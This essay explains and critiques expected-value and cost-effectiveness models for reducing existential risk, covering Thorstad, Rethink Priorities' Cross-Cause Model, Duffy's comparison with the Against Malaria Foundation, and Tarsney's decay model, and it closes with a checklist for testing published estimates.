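Even if the time of perils hypothesis is probably false, the constant-risk figure understates the expected value of reducing risk. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the 10% cut is worth 160v, as in the best case in Thorstad's table, and a 99% chance that it is worth 0.1v. The average is about 1.7v, or 17 times the value in the likely scenario. Using Shulman's 50% in place of the 1% would give about 80v, and Rendall's 5–10% would give about 8v to 16v.

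Averaging the possible risks before calculating the chance of survival also gives the wrong answer. If a permanent risk is equally likely to be 20% or 0.01% per century, humanity's chance of surviving 100 centuries is about 49.5%, nearly all of it from the lower-risk scenario. Using the average risk of about 10% would instead give a chance of about 0.003%. Shulman cites a related result by the economist Martin Weitzman, who showed that the lowest plausible discount rate dominates over long periods. Economists have disputed Weitzman's justification for averaging financial discount factors, but averaging chances of survival follows from ordinary probability.

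In an earlier forum reply, Thorstad agreed that even a one in a million chance of a strong time of perils would give reducing existential risk astronomical value under many assumptions. But he argues that low credences still reduce this value. If the best work on the long-term future looked 10^15 times better than the alternatives, a credence of 10^-5 would reduce that to 10^10. Doubts about whether the future will be good, or whether the moral theory is right, would then remove further orders of magnitude. He calls this "shedding zeroes". The exact hypothesis also matters, because a future in which risk falls but occasionally returns to today's level is worth far less than one in which it stays low.

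These discounts compound quickly. The safe scenario contributes 1.6v of the 1.7v average. One more tenfold discount would reduce that contribution to 0.16v, and a second would reduce it to 0.016v, which is less than the cut in risk is worth if risk never falls.

Thorstad also denies that 1% is a natural default. People can invent any number of futures with enormous stakes, and most of them must have tiny probabilities because they exclude one another. For example, he would give a probability below 10^-100 to a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, whose argument he was criticising, replied in the comments that the time of perils hypothesis is far more credible than that. Yetter-Chappell had used 1% only to illustrate how expected value works, and he complained that Thorstad's published paper had called the arguments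 for the hypothesis inconclusive without showing that its probability was negligible.

Yetter-Chappell is right that the paper's inconclusive arguments leave room for a 1% credence in a safe future, which is enough to change the answer. How small that credence can be and still matter depends on how value grows. If value is constant, the cut is worth 160v in the safe future, so a credence of about one in 1,600 doubles the 0.1v estimate, and much smaller credences hardly affect it. If value grows quadratically, the cut is worth about 32 billion v in the same future, and a credence of one in seven billion is enough to double the 4.5v estimate. Nobody can tell a credence of one in seven billion from one in seven trillion, so an estimate that depends on credences this small is very fragile.

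## Comparing the result with global health

Comparing these results with health charities requires converting years of today's world into life-years and dividing by the cost of the action. With 8 billion people alive, a 0.01% cut in risk lasting five years is worth about 4 million life-years if risk is constant, and about 71 million in Muñoz Morán's time of perils scenario. If a good health charity averts a DALY for $100, the cut would be equally cost-effective at $400 million in the first case and $7.1 billion in the second. Nobody has measured what such a cut would cost, and published guesses differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

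### How the Cross-Cause Model works

The Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model, which Rethink Priorities released in 2023, reports results in DALYs averted per $1,000. It takes estimates for health charities from outside evaluators such as GiveWell and puts a range around them, but for extinction risk it simulates possible futures.

Users enter a range for the project's cost, its chance of having any effect, its chance of doing harm, the fraction of yearly risk it removes, and the annual risk in each of several "risk eras". The model draws one value from each range, then randomly determines whether the project works and whether a catastrophe happens. It does this 150,000 times and averages the results. In most runs the project achieves nothing, because no catastrophe would have happened or because one happens anyway. In a few runs it prevents extinction, and in others it causes an extinction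 that would not otherwise have happened. The model also counts smaller catastrophes, and preventing them accounts for much of the value of its default projects on natural disasters and biosecurity.

The model treats how long a project affects risk separately from how long the benefits of survival are counted. It assumes that a project changes risk for only "a few decades". The overview gives no exact number of years, so anyone using the model to value a five-year law would need to check what duration the calculation assumes. The benefits of survival are counted for 1,000 years, up to 3023, with a population limited by what Earth can support. Users can extend that horizon and change the risk in each era. For a project with lasting effects, such as helping to build an aligned superintelligence, Rethink Priorities suggested setting risk very low after the next century and treating the project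 as a small increase in the chance of reaching that low-risk period.

The horizon has a large effect even without space settlement. In the earlier example that ran to year 10,000, halving risk for five years was worth 28.6 years of today's world. If the count stops at year 1,000, the same cut is worth about 4.3 years.

### Why longer horizons need billions of runs

If users extend the horizon far enough, people in the model settle other star systems, spreading at a constant speed in every direction. The settled volume grows with the cube of both speed and time. Doubling the speed therefore multiplies the population by eight, and doubling the time until extinction multiplies the total number of life-years by about sixteen. Doubling the value of each life only doubles the total value. This is why Rethink Priorities found that time to extinction and speed of expansion mattered most.

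The averages then become unstable. One forum reader pointed out that a project might have a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting extinction, so 150,000 runs would include, on average, only one or two in which it did. About 22% of the time, they would include none. Another reader ran into this problem with a small biosecurity project. The reader set the speed of expansion to 90% of the speed of light, the length of the future to 100 million years and the later annual risk to one in 100 million, and still never got much more than 1,000 DALYs per $1,000. Rethink Priorities replied that the runs had probably included smaller catastrophes but no extinctions.

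The sign of the average can change from one set of runs to the next. If a quarter of a project's effects are harmful, about a quarter of the sets may average below zero, because one extreme run can outweigh all the others. Rethink Priorities found that the results settle only after billions of runs. With a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting extinction, a billion runs would contain about 10,000 in which the project averts it. The first reader proposed a method that needs less computation, which is to calculate the chance of averting extinction directly and simulate only the value of survival.

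Running the model more times does not correct wrong inputs. The model draws each parameter independently, so it cannot represent a link between, for example, the chance that a project backfires and the speed at which humanity later expands. Rethink Priorities warns that such a link could make the expected value massively negative.

### Whether to stop at 1,000 years

One forum reader called the 1,000-year default extremely short for anyone who gives future people full weight, but several times too long for a common-sense case based on the next few generations. Rethink Priorities described the default as a compromise within a divided team. Another critic thought the defaults left out a factor of more than 10^20 and proposed valuing survival through the time of perils at 10^70 happy lives.

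In *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, Vasco Grilo takes the opposite view and supports counting no effects after 3023, arguing that the measurable effects of health projects fade to zero over years or decades and the effects of preventing extinction should fade too. The analogy is weak because a health project's effects can fade when other people would eventually have produced the same benefits, but nobody is left to make up for an extinction. The effects of preventing extinction would fade quickly only if humanity would soon have died out anyway, or if something equally good would have replaced it. The model's risk eras already account for the first possibility, so a cut-off that relies on it discounts for the same danger twice.

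Grilo has a better argument about the size of the future. Under some distributions, 10^70 future lives are far less probable than 10^50, but people tend to treat the two as similarly likely. In Grilo's example, a power law, the probability density at 10^70 is 10^-40 times the density at 10^50, but the range of outcomes around 10^70 is 10^20 times as wide. That range is therefore 10^-20 times as probable and its outcomes are 10^20 times as valuable, so the two ranges contribute equally to expected value. With a slightly steeper distribution the largest futures would hardly matter, and with a slightly shallower one they would outweigh everything else. No data can settle which distribution is right, and a cut-off makes the results usable only by leaving this question out.

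Rethink Priorities' newer model, which guides a donation fund launched in May 2026, uses weights instead of one cut-off. It adds up a project's effects in each of six periods, from the first five years to everything beyond 500, and multiplies each total by a weight between 0 and 1. One weight in Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* allows for "wash-out", the possibility that effects fade or that the future is smaller than assumed. This weight combines persistence with the duration of survival, so a user who has already shortened either one elsewhere could easily count the same doubt twice. The weights depend on when people benefit, so a law that lapses after five years can still be credited with lives in the year 2600.

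Staff at Rethink Priorities wrote on the forum that their catastrophic-risk estimates largely assume a time of perils, and that even temporary reductions in risk raise the chance of reaching later years. Giving any meaningful weight to the period beyond 500 years produces very large scores for these projects. The model divides the budget among 14 worldviews to keep that period from determining the whole allocation. Five of these worldviews, which together hold 30% of the credence, give no weight to anything after the first century. The staff acknowledged that risk might never fall, and listed this as something to add to the model.

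### Counting only the next few generations

In a 2023 report for Rethink Priorities, Laura Duffy counts only people living in the next 120 to 180 years, assuming that population and quality of life stay near today's levels. Duffy compares twelve hypothetical $100 million projects with the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which buys bed nets and in this model averts 19.1 DALYs per $1,000.

The projects differ in their chance of having any effect, their chance of doing harm and the amount of risk they remove if they succeed. Six of them are:

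| Scenario | Chance of any effect | Chance that an effect is good | Expected reduction (basis points per $1 billion) | DALYs averted per $1,000 | Multiple of AMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 55% | 0.2 | 13 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 90% | 55% | 0.8 | 88 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 90% | 90% | 1.6 | 188 | 9.8 |
| 5 | 90% | 55% | 1.5 | 200 | 10.5 |
| 6 | 90% | 90% | 3.2 | 374 | 20 |
| 7 | 90% | 90% | 7.2 | 844 | 44 |

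Duffy's threshold is 1.5 basis points per $1 billion, and a project above it is at least ten times as cost-effective as AMF. From the figures in the table, each basis point per $1 billion works out at about 120 DALYs per $1,000, so a project matches AMF at about 0.16 basis points per $1 billion. Clatterbuck, in her talk on the report, describes projects below the threshold as roughly comparable to AMF, which is true only in Duffy's sense that any two causes within a factor of ten are competitive. She reports that researchers typically expect an effective project to remove 0.1 to 10 basis points per $1 billion, which would make it between 0.6 and 60 times as cost-effective as AMF.

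These basis points are absolute cuts in cumulative risk over the whole period, so how long a cut lasts matters only through its effect on that total. Duffy lists the timing and persistence of the cuts among the things still to be modelled. Suppose annual risk stays at 0.2229% for 150 years. Spending $1 billion would then remove 1.5 basis points of cumulative risk if it cut annual risk by about 1.9% for five years, or by about 0.09% for a century. Duffy's model would give both cuts the same value, although the five-year cut acts sooner and so protects more years within the period.

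The model also seems to count the full 150 years for each extinction averted, since 120 DALYs per basis point is what 8 billion people living another 150 years would give. If extinction were equally likely at any time in those 150 years, preventing it would save half as many years on average, and the threshold would be about 3 basis points.

The chance of doing harm also matters. Scenarios 4 and 5 have almost the same expected value, but an effect in scenario 5 has a 45% chance of being harmful, compared with 10% in scenario 4. Duffy finds that for a donor even mildly averse to wasting money or doing damage, scenario 5 is worse than doing nothing, while scenario 4 is still worthwhile.

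### A $250 billion biosecurity programme

In 2017 the biosecurity researchers Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of a $250 billion programme that would remove 1% of the extinction risk from biological causes. Thorstad recalculated their results in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, allowing for the other risks humanity would still face.

Thorstad's figures for their first model correspond to a biological risk of 0.5% to 2% this century, so the programme removes 0.5 to 2 basis points. At a total risk of 20% per century, 2 basis points is a relative cut of 0.1%. If the cut lasts for one century, it is worth 0.001v in the simple model. With 10 billion people, v is a trillion life-years. The programme therefore gains a billion life-years at $250 each, or $1,000 each if biological risk is 0.5%. If the same relative cut applies in every century,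 it is worth about five times as much.

The same method gives these costs per life-year at a lower total risk:

| Total risk per century | Cut lasts one century | Cut lasts for all centuries |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $250 to $1,000 | $50 to $200 |
| 1% | $25 to $50 | $0.25 to $0.50 |

A draft of Thorstad's paper gives $13 as the lowest one-century cost when total existential risk is 1%. That figure requires a biological risk of 2%, which is more than the total. Capping biological risk at 1% raises the lowest cost to $25.

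Thorstad's benchmark for global health is about $100 per life-year. At 20% risk, the programme costs more than this if its effect lasts one century. If the effect is permanent, the programme meets the benchmark when biological risk is above about 1%. If the effect lasted ten years, the programme would cost roughly $2,500 to $10,000 per life-year. At 1% risk, shortening the effect from permanent to one century multiplies the cost by about 100, but the programme still meets the benchmark. Persistence therefore changes the cost most when risk is low, although in this comparison it affects whether the programme meets the benchmark only when risk is high.

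The permanent case is generous because it assumes that a single payment reduces risk forever. If maintaining the reduction required another $250 billion every century, the cost at 20% risk would return to between $250 and $1,000.

Estimates of how much extinction risk a given sum removes can differ greatly, even without disagreement about the future. The programme removes only 0.002 to 0.008 basis points per $1 billion, at most a twentieth of the break-even point implied by Duffy's figures, whereas Clatterbuck's reported range starts at 0.1. Extinction work within Clatterbuck's range becomes competitive with global health within a few generations, but work with results like this programme's needs many later centuries of benefits to justify the spending.

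### Cumulative risk in the cost of a life-year

The cost per life-year is much lower if we assume that surviving this century brings a million years of life for 10 billion people, or 10^16 life-years. The biosecurity programme then costs 13 to 50 cents per life-year. But this calculation, like Bostrom's, leaves out cumulative risk. With an existential risk of 20% per century, humanity's chance of lasting even 1,000 centuries is about 10^-97.

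One forum commenter used this number to argue that Thorstad's *Three mistakes* is mostly mistaken, because its reasoning gives an astronomically low probability to a robust interstellar civilisation. This is a fair objection to using $250 to $1,000 as a final estimate, since few people are certain that risk will stay at 20%. A 1% credence in the million-year future would lower the one-century cost to about $12 to $48. Thorstad's calculation is still a valid objection to combining a permanently high risk with a price of 13 cents.

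In another reply, a forum commenter argued that if risk is concentrated in the next few centuries, it should be comparatively easy to reduce, because people can act on the danger directly. Grilo answered that the results of an action are also hard to predict in a period of rapid change. Both could be true, in which case donors would have more opportunities to reduce risk but also more ways to increase it by accident.

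### When later events erase the difference

In a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, the long-term option slightly raises the chance that a civilisation exists 1,000 years from now. Instead of tracking extinction risk century by century, the model assumes that after those 1,000 years, events that would erase this difference occur at a constant annual rate, k. A later catastrophe might destroy the civilisation that the action saved, or a civilisation might arise where the action had failed, for example if another intelligent species evolved. The chance that the difference survives t more years is e^(−kt).

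Tarsney finds that, with fast settlement of space, the long-term option beats the near-term one if k is below 0.000135 per year, which means the difference would last more than 7,400 years on average. With Thorstad's slower settlement, the threshold falls to 0.0000145 per year, so the difference would have to last more than about 69,000 years on average.

In Muñoz Morán's time of perils scenario, the later extinction risk is 0.0001 per year, which falls between these two thresholds. At that risk, the long-term option is better if settlement is fast and worse if it is slow. His constant risk of 0.002229 per year is too high for the long-term option to be better in either case. Extinction is only one of the events that could erase the difference, so k should be somewhat higher than the extinction risk.

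The result depends much more on k than on cost. If value grows with the cube of time and expansion never stops, the value of the long-term option is proportional to 1/k^4, so halving k multiplies it by 16. Making the option ten times as expensive lowers the threshold for k by a factor of only about 1.8. Donors can investigate costs far more easily than they can estimate k, which nobody can measure directly.

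### The health side of the comparison

The 2023 Cross-Cause Model counts up to 1,000 years of benefits for extinction work but represents health charities by a fixed range of costs per DALY. A forum reader objected that this leaves out the later effects of health and poverty programmes. For example, by one estimate, each dollar of cash transfers produced $2.50 of extra output in the local economy. Rethink Priorities agreed that such effects exist but thought that modelling them would make the results depend too heavily on which ones it chose to include.

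If saving a life also changes the size of later generations, a longer horizon adds value to global health work as well as to existential risk reduction, so omitting this effect matters more as the horizon gets longer. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, use standard population growth models to dispute the claim that preventing extinction must be the top priority for anyone who gives all generations equal weight.

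### Checking a published estimate

Suppose an organisation reports that $10 million of its work removes 0.02 basis points of extinction risk. That is 2 basis points per $1 billion, which by Duffy's figures makes it about 13 times as cost-effective as AMF. A reader can test the claim as follows:

- Find out whether the cut is relative or absolute, and which risk it applies to. If the 2 basis points are a relative cut in a total risk of 20%, the work is only about 2.5 times as cost-effective as AMF. If total risk is 2%, it is a quarter as cost-effective.
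- Look for persistence and the horizon as separate numbers. Change each one on its own, and make sure that a general discount for uncertainty does not include either of them again.
- Recalculate with the same risk in every later century. If the work then loses to AMF, the claim depends on a time of perils.
- Remove space settlement and growth in population.
- Ask how likely the work is to do harm. Going from a 10% to a 45% chance that an effect is harmful halves the expected reduction in Duffy's scenarios.
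- If the estimate comes from a simulation, run it again with the same inputs. A large change means that there were too few runs.
- Check the price of the alternative. AMF averts a DALY for about $52 in Duffy's model, roughly half of Thorstad's benchmark, so a project that costs $75 per life-year beats one and loses to the other.
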